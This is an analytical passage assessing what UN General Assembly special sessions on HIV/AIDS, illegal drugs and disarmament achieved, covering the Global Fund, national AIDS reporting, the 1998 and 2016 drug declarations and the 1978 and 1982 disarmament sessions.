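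In the Declaration, states supported setting up the fund "on an urgent basis" and asked UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on AIDS, to launch a public fund-raising campaign for it by 2002. Leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial economies, backed the fund at their summit in Genoa in July 2001. Officials spent the autumn working out how to run it. The fund opened in Geneva in January 2002, slightly late, and approved its first grants that April.

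The session endorsed the Global Fund but did not create it. The Fund is not a UN body, and the Assembly neither appoints its board nor pays for it. The session gave the idea the formal support of every UN member, including the countries that would apply for grants, and gave donors an occasion to announce pledges. Many early pledges came in the two months before the session, but the approaching Genoa meeting, which the biggest donors were due to attend anyway, may have prompted them instead. Without the session, a similar fund would most likely have opened a little later, perhaps with fewer developing countries involved in its design.

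The endorsement did not guarantee money for the Fund either. At the 2003 review, the Assembly's president, Julian Hunte, contrasted the progress so far with the Fund's financial shortfall (UN News, 2003).

### How countries came to report on themselves

The Declaration asked for periodic national reviews and at least one full day of debate in the Assembly each year. The Secretary-General then assigned UNAIDS to monitor how every country carried out the Declaration, and UNAIDS built a much more thorough system than the text required. Alfvén and colleagues describe how it worked.

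In 2002 UNAIDS and its partners agreed on a core set of indicators, using existing measures where they could. The indicators covered government action and spending, people's knowledge of HIV and their behaviour, the spread of the virus, and the world's overall contribution. A reference group of officials, researchers, agencies and campaigners oversaw their selection. Before each round of reporting, UNAIDS issued guidelines that defined every indicator and explained how to collect the data.

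Each country then gathered figures from household surveys, clinics and budgets. UNAIDS recommended that officials review the figures in a workshop with campaigners and international agencies and agree on them before submitting them. Its staff checked the reports for arithmetical errors, impossible values and gaps, raised problems with the country's technicians, and compared the results with data held by major funders. UNAIDS then published every report. It also posted advisers in many countries from 2004 and helped poorer governments with the initial costs. Countries reported every two years until 2012 and then annually.

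One part of the report was a questionnaire on laws and policies. The government filled in one section, and civil society groups and international agencies filled in the other. Some questions appeared in both, so anyone could compare the answers. *Identifying structural barriers to an effective HIV response* (Gruskin, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013) compared them for the 171 countries that returned the questionnaire in 2010. It looked at laws that made it harder for particular groups to get HIV services.

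| Group obstructed by law | Governments that reported this | Countries where civil society reported it |
|---|---|---|
| People who inject drugs | 48 | 68 |
| Men who have sex with men | 44 | 62 |
| Sex workers | 59 | 80 |
| Any of these groups | 78 | 106 |

Without the second section, the UN would have had no official notice of such laws in at least 28 countries. Some answers also gave useful detail. Malaysian respondents, for example, explained that the law forbade people to carry needles outside healthcare settings, although the government ran a programme to make drug use safer. However, the questionnaire was weakened because each country's government vetted and submitted both halves.

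Most countries took part in the early reporting, but nearly all left gaps in their data. Kort writes that 147 states sent in reports for the 2008 review, only one of them with data on all 25 indicators, and that more than 40 states sent nothing. *A decade of investments in monitoring the HIV epidemic* (Alfven, McDougal and colleagues, 2014) counts 153 reports for 2008, perhaps because some came in late. It counts 143 for 2006 and 182 for 2010.

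The quality of the data also improved, at least in developing countries with large epidemics. Alfven and McDougal's team scored 22 of these countries on whether they could produce data from population surveys, studies of high-risk groups and clinics. The average score rose from 52% in 2006 to 89% in 2010. In the 43 countries with usable budget figures, monitoring took only 1.4% of AIDS spending in 2010, compared with the 5% to 10% usually advised.

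In their 2017 review, Alfvén and colleagues, several of whom had worked at UNAIDS, drew lessons for other UN goals. They recommended tying each indicator to a target that governments have adopted, keeping the list of indicators short, and revising it after every round. They also recommended that national authorities run the process with civil society taking part, and that the results be public. Above all, they wanted the data to be useful to the country itself, because a ministry that uses its own figures has a reason to keep collecting them after foreign support shrinks.

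They also cite the AIDS reports as evidence that a non-binding instrument can be "remarkably effective" in producing commitments, action and accountability. Their figures show that it produced reports, but it is harder to establish whether those reports changed policy. The reports still had large gaps. Even in the best years, only about half of countries had data on condom use among men who have sex with men. Until the 2015 round, governments could also resubmit an old survey result as if it were current.

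Reporting may have led to results through funding. The Global Fund and PEPFAR, the US government's AIDS programme, used the published country data when handling grant applications and checking their own figures. A health ministry that reported well therefore helped its own case for money. This may be why reporting rates were consistently very high in sub-Saharan Africa and lower in western Europe and North America, where governments had no grants to win. If so, another UN process with no fund behind it could copy the indicators and guidelines and still get thin reports.

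### Who else deserves credit

Alfven and McDougal's team report that AIDS spending grew eightfold in the ten years after the session, to $16.8 billion in 2011. Much of the increase came from PEPFAR, which President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 with a promise of $15 billion over five years. PEPFAR grew mainly out of American politics, where churches, campaigners and Bush's own advisers pushed for it, and it ran largely through American channels. The session may have helped to make large-scale AIDS spending respectable, but it's hard to argue that the US government acted to keep a promise made at the session.

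Cheaper drugs meant that the same money could treat many more people. At $10,000 per person a year, $1 million treats 100 people for a year. At Cipla's price of $350, it treats more than 2,800, and at the roughly $100 that generic combinations later cost, it treats about 10,000. Cipla made its decisive offer four months before the session, so the Declaration cannot have caused it.

Poor countries also needed to know that they could make or buy generic drugs without being punished under trade rules. The Declaration said only that the effect of trade agreements on access to drugs "needs to be evaluated further". The session kept up the pressure on drug companies over the following months, but the legal reassurance came in November 2001, when trade ministers meeting at Doha declared that the World Trade Organization's patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health.

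Activists contributed to nearly all of this. Protests and a court battle in South Africa helped persuade 39 drug companies to drop their lawsuit against the country's medicines law in April 2001. Campaigners were a driving force behind the Declaration, according to Alfvén and colleagues. Because activism contributed to both the session and the later reforms, some of the influence that appears to be the session's came from the campaigners.

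UNAIDS now estimates that new infections peaked at 3.5 million in 1994, as The Straits Times' *World HIV fight under pressure despite progress* reports. That was seven years before the session, so the session did not start the decline. It is more likely to have affected deaths, which kept rising until about 2004 and then fell as treatment spread. Funding and cheap drugs made wider treatment possible, and the session had some influence on funding but very little on drug prices.

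### From consensus in 2001 to a divided vote in 2026

The Assembly has adopted five more declarations on AIDS, all at high-level meetings rather than special sessions. In 2006 it promised to work towards universal access to prevention and treatment by 2010. In 2011 it set its first numerical target for treatment, 15 million people by 2015, and the world reached it nine months early. In 2016 it took up the goal of ending AIDS as a public health threat by 2030, which it now defines as cutting new infections and deaths by 90% from 2010 levels.

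The 2021 declaration set interim targets for 2025 of fewer than 370,000 new infections and fewer than 250,000 deaths a year, according to the Manila Bulletin's *UN General Assembly adopts political declaration to end AIDS by 2030* (2021). UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) reports 1.2 million infections and 570,000 deaths for 2025. The world missed both targets badly, but infections were still 43% lower than in 2010 and deaths 57% lower. About 32 million people were on treatment. Some places saw sharp reversals, such as a 77% rise in infections in the Middle East and North Africa.

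By 2026 the consensus had gone. According to the United Nations, delegates disagreed about which outside groups should take part in that year's meeting, so even the resolution on how to organise it went to a vote, passing by 136 to 3. The Assembly adopted the new declaration on 23 June by 149 votes to 8, with 14 abstentions. The United States and Russia both voted against it. *US and Russia Vote Against UN Political Declaration on HIV/AIDS* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the American delegate objected to "divisive topics" and to the wording on technology transfer, while Russia said it could not accept at least 20 provisions. A European Union amendment restored the term "key populations", meaning the groups most at risk, to the text. In 2001, states had reached unanimity by leaving those groups out of the declaration.

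The declaration sets a target of $21.9 billion a year for low- and middle-income countries by 2030. It also commits states to report annually and to meet again in 2031, according to UNAIDS's *The 2026 UN Political Declaration on HIV/AIDS* (2026). But funding was falling. Down To Earth's *HIV funding falls by $1.5 billion, putting 2030 AIDS goal at risk* (2026) reports that only $17.6 billion was available in 2025, 59% of it from the countries' own resources. International funding fell by 18% in one year, from $8.8 billion to $7.3 billion, the lowest level in nearly two decades.

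The biggest difference came from the United States, the largest donor. President Donald Trump halted all American HIV funding after taking office in January 2025 and restored life-saving work days later, but most prevention programmes remained restricted, according to The Financial Express' *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls 18%*. US contributions for the year fell by 26%, and payments by the Global Fund fell by 13%.

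Prevention suffered most because it relied heavily on external donors, who paid for almost 80% of it in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024. According to allAfrica's *Decades of Gains Against Aids Could Unravel As HIV Funding Dries Up*, around 446,000 fewer people received drugs that prevent infection in 2025 than in 2024, across the countries that reported, and condom distribution fell from 3 billion to 2.7 billion. UNAIDS warns that its estimates of infections don't yet reflect the full effect. The cuts broke no law, since the 2001 Declaration gave poor countries no claim on donors that cut their funding, even though states had reaffirmed it at every later meeting.

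### How the session does on the six tests

| Test | Verdict on the 2001 session |
|---|---|
| Clear and dated commitment | Passed for prevention and spending, failed for treatment |
| Agreement of the states that matter most | Passed in 2001, at the price of not naming the groups most at risk |
| New money | Passed, though PEPFAR and the Global Fund had other origins |
| A new or changed institution | Partly passed: UNAIDS gained a large monitoring role, and the Global Fund gained an endorsement |
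| Regular reporting | Passed, after a slow start |
| Measurable change in the problem | The problem changed greatly, but only a modest share of the credit can go to the session |

The result of the last test depends on what would have happened without the session. If Annan's appeal, the G8 summit, the fall in drug prices, Doha and PEPFAR had all gone ahead anyway, most of the people who were on treatment by 2010 would probably still have been on it. Some might have started later, because the Global Fund would have opened later or raised less at first. The epidemic was killing well over a million people a year, so even a short delay would have mattered, and the session could have saved many lives even if it deserves only a modest share of the credit. The available evidence is not enough to estimate how many.

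The reporting system is easier to trace to the session. Governments asked for monitoring in the session's declaration, the Secretary-General assigned it to UNAIDS in response, and UNAIDS built the first indicators around the declaration's targets. Without the session, UNAIDS would still have tracked the epidemic, and some countries would have sent it data. It is much less likely that 171 countries would have returned a questionnaire on their own laws and policies, as they did in 2010, or that the form would have had a section reserved for governments' critics.

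## What did the three sessions on drugs achieve?

The General Assembly has held three special sessions on illegal drugs, in 1990, 1998 and 2016. Each time, governments met under the same treaties of 1961, 1971 and 1988, which require states to restrict drugs such as cannabis, cocaine and heroin to medical and scientific use.

Most of the detailed research on these sessions comes from organisations that want to relax the treaty system. The most prolific is the International Drug Policy Consortium (IDPC), a network of campaign groups. It often works with the Transnational Institute (TNI), a research and advocacy group in Amsterdam, and with a drug policy centre at Swansea University. Several of the studies below share authors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

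### 1990: a request from Colombia

Colombia asked for the first session after the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar ordered the murder of Luis Carlos Galán, the leading presidential candidate, who was killed in August 1989. A month later President Virgilio Barco told the Assembly that rich countries should reduce their demand for drugs, restrict arms sales, stop banks from laundering drug money and pay fair prices for Colombian coffee (Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, *UNGASS 2016*, 2016).

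At the session of 20 to 23 February 1990, governments agreed a 30-point declaration and a 100-paragraph programme, and proclaimed a Decade against Drug Abuse. They pledged to cut demand in consumer countries and to help farmers replace drug crops with legal ones. But according to *General Assembly message to world*, they named no sum of money, although the UN's drug work was already short by $33 million to $35 million over two years. Margaret Anstee, who coordinated that work, warned that the war against drugs might be lost for lack of funds.

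### 1998: eliminate or significantly reduce

The second session, from 8 to 10 June 1998, had the slogan "A Drug Free World – We Can Do It!" In the political declaration, which TNI's *UNGASS Resolutions on the world drug problem* reproduces, governments committed themselves to strategies for "eliminating or significantly reducing" the illegal cultivation of coca, cannabis and opium poppy by 2008. They also promised "significant and measurable results in the field of demand reduction" by the same year. They set 2003 as the date for laws against money-laundering and new programmes to reduce demand. States would report every two years to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the UN's policymaking body on drugs.

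These promises had deadlines, but outsiders could hardly check whether they had been kept. The declaration set no figure for reducing demand. It also gave no baseline and did not define "significantly", so a government that cut its coca fields by 10% could claim success while its critics called the same cut a failure.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published the following estimates around the deadline. They are approximate, and the office later revised some of them.

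| UN estimate | 1998 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Land under opium poppy | 238,000 hectares | 189,000 hectares |
| Opium production | 4,300 tonnes | About 8,000 tonnes |
| Land under coca | 191,000 hectares | 168,000 hectares |
| Potential cocaine production | 825 tonnes | 845 tonnes |
| People who had used an illegal drug in the past year | About 180 million | 155–250 million |

Farmers grew both crops on less land, but this did not reduce the supply of drugs. Most poppy cultivation had moved to Afghanistan, where a field yields far more opium than one in Myanmar, and world opium output nearly doubled. The UN had no reliable figure for the land used to grow cannabis. The range of estimates for drug use was so wide that nobody could tell whether use had risen or fallen, so the promise of "measurable" results could not be tested.

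Governments reviewed the targets at a meeting of the commission in Vienna in March 2009. In their plan of action, they conceded that they had not significantly reduced the world's drug crops and had met the demand target "only to a limited extent", according to *Edging forward* (Bridge, Hallam and colleagues, 2021). They then set a new deadline of 2019 to "eliminate or reduce significantly and measurably" cultivation, production and demand.

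UNODC estimated that by 2019 potential cocaine production had roughly doubled to about 1,800 tonnes, and some 275 million people were using drugs. IDPC complained that neither governments nor UNODC had formally reviewed the decade. Common Dreams (2018) reported that IDPC's own review found almost no effect on global supply. At their 2019 meeting, ministers acknowledged that drug markets had expanded, reaffirmed the old goals and called them "aspirational".

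### Why three presidents wanted another session

The Assembly had not planned a special session for 2016. In October 2012 the governments of Colombia, Guatemala and Mexico, where drug violence had killed tens of thousands of people, jointly called for one. They wanted a review of every option, "including regulatory or market measures", which would open the legal sale of some drugs to discussion. Mexico's president, Felipe Calderón, told the Assembly that if rich countries could not reduce consumption, they should at least stop the flow of money to criminals. If they could do neither, he said, it was time to explore market alternatives.

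That December, the Assembly agreed to hold the session, which was then more than three years away. Ban Ki-moon, then the UN Secretary-General, urged governments to use the time for a wide-ranging debate that considered all the options.

### How the negotiations in Vienna narrowed the text

In December 2014, member states decided that the drugs commission would lead the preparations and that the Assembly's president would "support, guide and stay involved". The commission put a board in charge, chaired by Egypt's ambassador in Vienna. Any UN member could take part, but many Caribbean and African countries have no permanent mission in Vienna. According to Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, most bargaining happened in informal meetings that campaign groups could not even observe.

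IDPC's account, *United Nations General Assembly Special Session (UNGASS) on the World Drug Problem* (2016), adds that organisers shut the European Union and African Union delegations out of some of these meetings. Negotiators could not use the formal sessions to reopen anything settled in them. The negotiators finished in the early hours of the commission's last day in March 2016.

The choice of preparatory body affected the result in at least two ways. First, the commission exists to carry out the three treaties, and its members limited the debate to what the treaties allow. This excluded the regulated markets that the three presidents had wanted to discuss. Second, many national delegations to the commission consist almost entirely of law enforcement and justice officials, according to Bewley-Taylor (2016) in *2016 United Nations General Assembly Special Session on the World Drug Problem*.

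A comparison with the Assembly's declarations on AIDS supports this explanation. The 2011 and June 2016 declarations, negotiated in New York, used the term "harm reduction", which means services such as clean needles and methadone that limit the damage from drug use without requiring people to stop. Governments negotiating the April 2016 drugs text in Vienna could not agree to use the term.

Vienna was only part of the reason the treaties were not reopened. The United States made reaffirming them its first demand in 2015, and the EU took a similar position that November. Because the G7 and many Asian, Middle Eastern and African governments supported that position, a committee in New York would probably not have reopened the treaties either.

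### Why the text came before the debate

The organisers had scheduled the adoption of the outcome document for the closing session. They moved it to the opening on 19 April because they feared that the agreement might fall apart during three days of speeches, as Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma explain. (In 1998 delegations had also been in a hurry. The committee of that session approved all the draft texts on the first afternoon, according to the United Nations.)

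Governments began to list their objections as soon as the Assembly had adopted the document by consensus. Switzerland, Brazil, Costa Rica, Norway and Uruguay regretted that it did not mention the death penalty for drug offences. Indonesia, speaking for itself and 14 other states, replied that each country had a sovereign right to decide. The EU then condemned the penalty on behalf of 56 countries. UNODC's director, Yury Fedotov, stressed that the consensus was "very broad" when a journalist asked how it could exist while some countries were legalising cannabis and others were executing people for trafficking it.

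Bridge and colleagues counted 66 states that spoke against the death penalty at the session and 16 that defended it. They also counted 46 that supported harm reduction, while only China and Singapore opposed harm reduction. Neither majority could change the adopted text.

### Seven themes and many conditions

Earlier texts had dealt with demand, supply and international cooperation. The 2016 document has seven themes:

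- reducing demand, including prevention and treatment
- access to controlled medicines
- reducing supply
- human rights, young people, women and communities
- new drugs and other emerging challenges
- international cooperation
- alternative development, meaning other livelihoods for people who depend on the drug trade.

The UN General Assembly's *Our joint commitment to effectively addressing and countering the world drug problem* (2016) does not contain the words "harm reduction", but it names some of the services, including "injecting equipment programmes" and naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. The commitment to them is weak. The paragraph on needles only invites national authorities "to consider" such measures in accordance with their own laws. IDPC counted 46 uses of "as appropriate" in the document, ten of "where appropriate" and 14 references to national legislation.

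The document says the treaties allow "sufficient flexibility" in national policy. Governments could agree to this phrase because each could interpret it in a way that required no change to its own policies. The EU took it to cover harm reduction and lighter penalties for personal use. The US government used it to defend cannabis sales in several American states. Russia and China backed it because the treaties permit stricter measures, which in their view include forced treatment and the death penalty.

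### Twenty-six years of changing words

Bridge and colleagues compared the main UN texts on drugs, from the first special session to the 2019 ministerial declaration. Their findings for the three special sessions are roughly as follows.

| Subject | 1990 | 1998 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate aim | A society free of illicit drugs and drug abuse | A society free of drug abuse | A society free of drug abuse |
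| Harm reduction | Policies to reduce the "risk and harm" of drug abuse, to prevent HIV | Reducing the "adverse consequences" of drug abuse | Needle programmes and naloxone, but not the term itself |
| Human rights | Little mention | A general pledge to respect them | A section of their own |
| Access to medicines | Brief references | Not in the political declaration | A section of their own |
| Civil society | One mention, on prevention and education | One mention, on promoting a drug-free society | Nine paragraphs, including a role in evaluating policy |

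The language on human rights, medicines and civil society became much fuller, but the language on harm reduction progressed less steadily. According to Bridge and colleagues, the 2016 wording, which took months to negotiate, was arguably no better than the 1990 phrase about risk and harm. In 2009 the chair took a straw poll on whether to mention harm reduction in a footnote, and 13 countries voted against it and 12 in favour.

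### Did new words lead to new policies?

Five years after the 2016 session, IDPC evaluated how far governments had carried out the session's recommendations. Its report, *Taking stock of half a decade of drug policy* (Nougier, Cots Fernández and Putri, 2021), concluded that the gap between commitments and actual change had widened. The report covered public health, development, human rights, civil society participation, cooperation among UN agencies, and how the UN measures success. It drew on UN data, academic research, civil society reports and testimony from people affected by drug policy.

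They found the most progress inside the UN. In 2018 the heads of its agencies adopted a common position that put health and human rights at the centre of drug policy, and human rights committees in Geneva began commenting on drug laws more often. In 2020 the commission revised the questionnaire that governments fill in each year, adding better questions on health services and alternatives to prison.

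Changes within countries were much harder to find. Deaths from drug use disorders rose from 154,811 in 2015 to 181,758 in 2019, and one in five prisoners worldwide was still held for a drug offence. Needle programmes are a more direct test of the 2016 session's effect, because it was the first session to endorse them by name. Nougier and colleagues give the following counts of countries with these services.

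| Service | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Needle and syringe programmes | 91 | 86 |
| The same in at least one prison | 8 | 10 |
| Substitution treatment, such as methadone | 79 | 84 |
| The same in prisons | 53 | 59 |

The number of countries with needle programmes fell after governments had endorsed them. This count is a crude measure because it treats a pilot project and a national service alike, but coverage was also low in the available data. Only nine of the 63 countries with data handed out more than 200 needles a year for each person who injects, which the evaluation counted as enough.

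The evaluation has limits. IDPC wanted particular reforms, had already published a guide to using the 2016 text to campaign for them, and based its evaluation on that guide. The evaluation had no comparison group, and the pandemic disrupted services in the last year it covered. Still, IDPC had fought for the text and so had a reason to find that it was working, but mostly found that it was not.

Drug policy changed in these years, often for reasons unconnected with the session. Uruguay and several American states had legalised cannabis before 2016, and Canada's plan to do so came from an election promise. Some governments became harsher. Rodrigo Duterte took office in the Philippines ten weeks after the session and began a campaign against drugs in which police and gunmen killed thousands of people. *¿Reforma o nueva frustración?* (2026), an opinion article in the Uruguayan weekly Brecha,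 calls his later arrest the decade's most promising development and sees little other progress. It cites a UNODC estimate that 10.1 million people came into contact with the police or courts over drug offences in 2023, about two-thirds of them for possession or use.

### How UNODC and the defenders of prohibition see it

UNODC has been more candid about failure than member states were in the declarations. In 2008 its director, Antonio Maria Costa, wrote of the "unintended consequences" of drug control, including a criminal black market and the stigma on people who use drugs. But the office has also defended the system as containment, and in the years around 2014 it described the drug market as broadly stable. This argument has some merit, since alcohol and tobacco, which are legal almost everywhere, have far more users than any controlled drug, so prohibition may well keep use down. However,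 any such effect would come from the treaties and national laws, which would have existed without the special sessions.

Governments that favour prohibition draw a different lesson from the missed targets. At the 2016 session Russia denied that the world had lost its war on drugs and said that winning it required more unity. Singapore declared itself drug-free and argued that harm reduction hurts users, their families and their communities. The African and South-East Asian regional groups reaffirmed the aim of a drug-free society, which campaign groups such as the World Federation Against Drugs also support.

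These governments and groups believe the targets failed because states did not try hard enough, while IDPC and TNI believe they failed because nobody can eliminate a market with so many willing buyers. The sessions' results do not settle this dispute, but neither side can name a target that governments met.

Governments' choice of measures is part of the problem. Bewley-Taylor notes that states usually report arrests, seizures and hectares of destroyed crops, which measure police activity but give little information about the drug market or the harm it does. Arrests can even add to that harm if rival dealers fight over the territory of those in prison.

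### From consensus to voting, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which usually adopts resolutions by consensus, voted to adopt a US resolution on overdoses despite objections from Russia and China. It was the commission's first resolution to mention harm reduction by name.

A year later the commission voted on every resolution, each time at the request of the United States. The Trump administration objected to references to gender, the World Health Organization and the UN's development goals. In 2026 the commission again voted on every resolution, and China and India requested some of the votes. IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026) reports that only Argentina and the United States voted against a resolution from Finland and Norway that mentioned harm reduction twice.

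The change also affected how diplomats negotiate. In 2026 the sponsors of a resolution on alternative development ended talks on the second day, with several paragraphs still in dispute, and put their text to a vote. Under the old practice they would have weakened the text until everyone agreed.

This suggests that the practice of deciding by consensus did more than the choice of Vienna to keep harm reduction out of the 2016 document. The commission still met in Vienna and had 53 members, but once it was willing to vote, it could adopt language it had refused for decades. But the votes have not made governments act on the new language, and the losing side may feel less bound by it.

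In 2025, Colombia proposed an independent review of the drug control system, which the commission also approved by vote, with 30 in favour, 3 against and 18 abstentions, according to IDPC's *Vienna After Consensus*. Laura Gil, then Colombia's ambassador in Vienna, explained the motive to the head of IDPC, Fordham, in the interview *Asking uncomfortable questions* (2026). She said Colombia had done what the treaties required and lost many lives doing so, yet was still the world's largest producer of cocaine.

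The review panel has 19 experts. According to UNODC's *Commission on Narcotic Drugs establishes Expert Panel for 2029 global drug policy*, the commission chose ten of them, the UN Secretary-General five, the board that monitors the drug treaties three, and the World Health Organization one. A Canadian and a Singaporean co-chair the panel. It asked the public to submit evidence by 15 November 2026 and should report in 2027, before governments conduct a full review in 2029, according to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *CND Expert Panel invites contributions to independent review of UN drug policy* (2026).

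Gil wants the panel to challenge the belief that the treaties cannot change, but its mandate is only to recommend ways to strengthen how states carry them out. In December 2026 the commission gave a vacant seat on the panel to Rodrigo Uprimny, a Colombian jurist who had written a foreword to IDPC's 2021 evaluation. *UN Drug Policy Meetings Bring Reform Signals and Disputes Over Development* (2026) reports that reformers welcomed the choice but worried about protecting the panel's independence.

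The 2016 session deserves a little credit for the panel. Some participants proposed an expert group, and although negotiators left it out of the text, the campaign around the session strengthened the network that kept asking for one. But a Colombian government that took office in 2022 determined to change drug policy initiated the panel nine years after the session, and creating it required a vote that the negotiators of 2016 would not have allowed.

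### The six tests

| Test | 1990 | 1998 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and dated commitment | Failed | Partly passed: dates, but no baselines or figures | Failed: many recommendations, few targets |
| Agreement of the states that matter most | Passed on paper | Passed on paper | Failed on the most disputed questions |
| New money | Failed | Failed: appeals, but no agreed sum | Failed |
| A new or changed institution | Partly passed: the UN merged its drug units later that year, but planning had begun earlier | Failed | Failed at the time; an expert panel followed in 2025 |
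| Regular reporting | Failed | Passed: a report every two years | Partly passed: a better questionnaire from 2020 |
| Measurable change in the problem | None that can be credited to the session | Target missed | None visible by 2021 |

The 1998 session did best on the first and fifth tests, and its deadline made it clear ten years later that it had failed. Even if the figures had improved, the session might have deserved none of the credit. The two steepest falls in world opium production since 1998 came in 2001 and 2023, after the Taliban banned poppy growing in Afghanistan. The Taliban did not hold Afghanistan's UN seat at either time and took no part in any of the three sessions.

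## What did the three sessions on disarmament achieve?

Most of the countries that pressed for a disarmament session had no nuclear weapons and little say in talks about them. They belonged to the non-aligned movement, a group of states outside both Cold War alliances. The movement proposed the session at its first summit, in Belgrade in 1961. The United Nations' *Special session of the General Assembly devoted to disarmament* lists six later conferences, from Cairo in 1964 to Lima in 1975, at which the movement repeated the proposal.

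Their main complaint was about the negotiating forum in Geneva. It had 31 members, the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired it, and neither France nor China took part. Many governments hoped to replace it with a world disarmament conference, but states disagreed even over how the nuclear powers should take part in the preparations. In August 1976, at a summit in Colombo, the non-aligned countries settled on a special session as the next best option (United Nations, 1979). Four months later, 72 countries proposed the session to the Assembly, which adopted the proposal without a vote.

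### How 149 governments agreed on a text in 1978

The session ran from 23 May to 30 June 1978. All 149 UN members attended, and 126 of them spoke, 20 through a head of state or prime minister. The American delegation included the actor Paul Newman, who offered other countries sensors and aerial photography to help them monitor ceasefires. *United Nations Special Session On Disarmament*, a report by the US Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, describes how delegates reached agreement.

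A preparatory committee of 54 states had met five times without agreeing on a draft. The non-aligned members wanted the nuclear powers to renounce first use, stop making nuclear weapons and end all tests. Two working groups and five drafting groups took over in New York, but they did not finish the draft either. The chairman of the main committee, Carlos Ortiz de Rozas of Argentina, then appealed to governments to give up their separate resolutions. Several withdrew theirs or did not press for a vote. In return, the final text listed 33 proposals and statements to be passed on for further study.

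India dropped two resolutions this way, one on nuclear tests and one on the use of nuclear weapons, but warned that it would revive them if the nuclear powers did nothing. The June consensus postponed the dispute until December 1978, when the Assembly voted to declare any use of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity.

### What the Final Document contains

The *Final Document of the Tenth Special Session of the General Assembly* has 129 paragraphs in four parts: an introduction, a declaration, a programme of action and a part on the bodies that discuss and negotiate disarmament. Governments set "general and complete disarmament" as the final goal, which would leave each country only the forces it needs to keep internal order and contribute to a UN peace force. Their immediate goal was to remove the danger of nuclear war.

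Under the declaration's principles for negotiators, no state should gain an advantage over others at any stage, agreements should include verification that satisfies everyone concerned, and the nuclear powers bear the main responsibility for nuclear disarmament. Governments also ranked their priorities: nuclear weapons first, then other weapons of mass destruction, then conventional weapons, then the size of armed forces. The document's next paragraph weakens this ranking by allowing states to negotiate on all four at once.

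The programme of action covers a ban on nuclear tests, an end to producing nuclear weapons and the material for them, a treaty against chemical weapons, new nuclear-weapon-free zones and smaller military budgets. It sets hardly any deadlines; governments were to act "at the earliest possible date" or "whenever feasible". They also conceded in paragraph 112 that they had treated some fundamental questions "only in very general terms".

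Even so, some states recorded objections. China called the passages on ending nuclear tests and production totally unacceptable, and France disagreed with those on limiting nuclear weapons. Brazil reserved its position on the whole document.

### New rules for old bodies

The part on machinery was more precise, and governments carried it out almost at once.

| Body | Before the session | After it |
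|---|---|---|
| Negotiating forum in Geneva | 31 members, with American and Soviet co-chairs | Places for the five nuclear powers and 35 others, with a new chair each month |
| Disarmament Commission | Two sessions in twenty years, in 1960 and 1965 | Open to every UN member, with a report to the Assembly each year |
| First Committee of the Assembly | Disarmament alongside other political subjects | Only disarmament and related security questions |
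| Advisory board | None | Experts who advise the Secretary-General on disarmament studies |

France took its seat in Geneva in 1979 and China in 1980, which brought all five recognised nuclear powers into one negotiating forum. France had objected to the old forum's co-chairmanship and its weak ties to the UN. The session ended the co-chairmanship and strengthened the forum's ties to the UN. France also proposed a disarmament research institute, which the UN opened in Geneva in 1980, and an international agency with its own monitoring satellites, which was never created.

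Kurt Waldheim, then UN Secretary-General, had suggested that states spend $1 million on disarmament for every $1 billion they spent on arms. World military spending was about $400 billion a year, so his formula would have raised about $400 million a year. Governments instead agreed to 20 fellowships for young officials and asked the UN to look for savings in its existing budget.

### Promises not to use nuclear weapons

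States without nuclear weapons wanted a binding guarantee that nobody would use such weapons against them. Instead, each nuclear power stated its own policy, and most did so during the session or shortly before it.

| Country | States covered by its promise | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Those bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 or a similar commitment | Void if the state attacks America or its allies together with a nuclear power |
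| Britain | Much the same | Much the same |
| Soviet Union | Those that renounce nuclear weapons | None may be on the state's territory |
| France | Those in nuclear-weapon-free zones | The zone must be covered by an agreement with France |
| China | All, under a promise dating from 1964 | None |

The Soviet condition excluded West Germany, for example, because it had American warheads on its soil. Yugoslavia regretted that the promises were not unequivocal, and Jordan called them inadequate. In the Final Document, the Assembly only noted the declarations and urged the nuclear powers to pursue "effective arrangements".

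Still, these promises are the clearest sign that the session influenced a superpower. When Secretary of State Cyrus Vance announced the American promise on 12 June 1978, he said one of President Carter's reasons was to improve the session's chances of success. The policy was still in place in 1995, when the United States restated it in similar terms shortly before states extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The other nuclear powers also restated their promises then.

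### Why the 1982 session failed

In 1978 governments put off the hardest question, the order and timing of disarmament. They asked the committee in Geneva to draft a Comprehensive Programme of Disarmament, a staged plan for reaching the final goal. The second special session, from 7 June to 10 July 1982, was supposed to adopt it.

The committee had worked on the plan for three years and sent a draft full of disputed passages to New York. Four drafting groups then met 44 times. According to the report that the UN General Assembly approved as the session's Concluding Document, they made some progress on objectives and principles but could not agree on the measures, the timetable or how to review progress. They could not agree whether the text should say "eliminate" or "avert" the danger of war, and they left nine rival versions of a clause about public opinion.

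Governments also disagreed about whether the plan should bind them, and some wanted a treaty. The chairman of the working group, Alfonso García Robles of Mexico, suggested instead that an envoy carry a copy to every capital for the national leader to sign. He won the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn, but his plan got no further.

Speakers at the closing meeting offered different explanations (UN General Assembly, 1982). The session's president, Ismat Kittani of Iraq, blamed the state of the world. Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, the US Senate had never approved the latest arms treaty with Moscow, and Israel had invaded Lebanon the day before the session opened. Brazil accused the nuclear powers of abandoning what they had accepted in 1978. The Dutch delegate wondered whether it had been sensible to seek one text on so many specialised negotiations, and the Swedish delegate complained of "unnecessary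 squabbles over procedure".

All of these explanations are partly true, but the Dutch one is the most useful for judging special sessions. The 1978 text succeeded partly because it left out dates and stages. Once diplomats had to add them, countries that had accepted the same principles found that they wanted different things. Better relations between Washington and Moscow would have helped, but would not have produced an agreed timetable.

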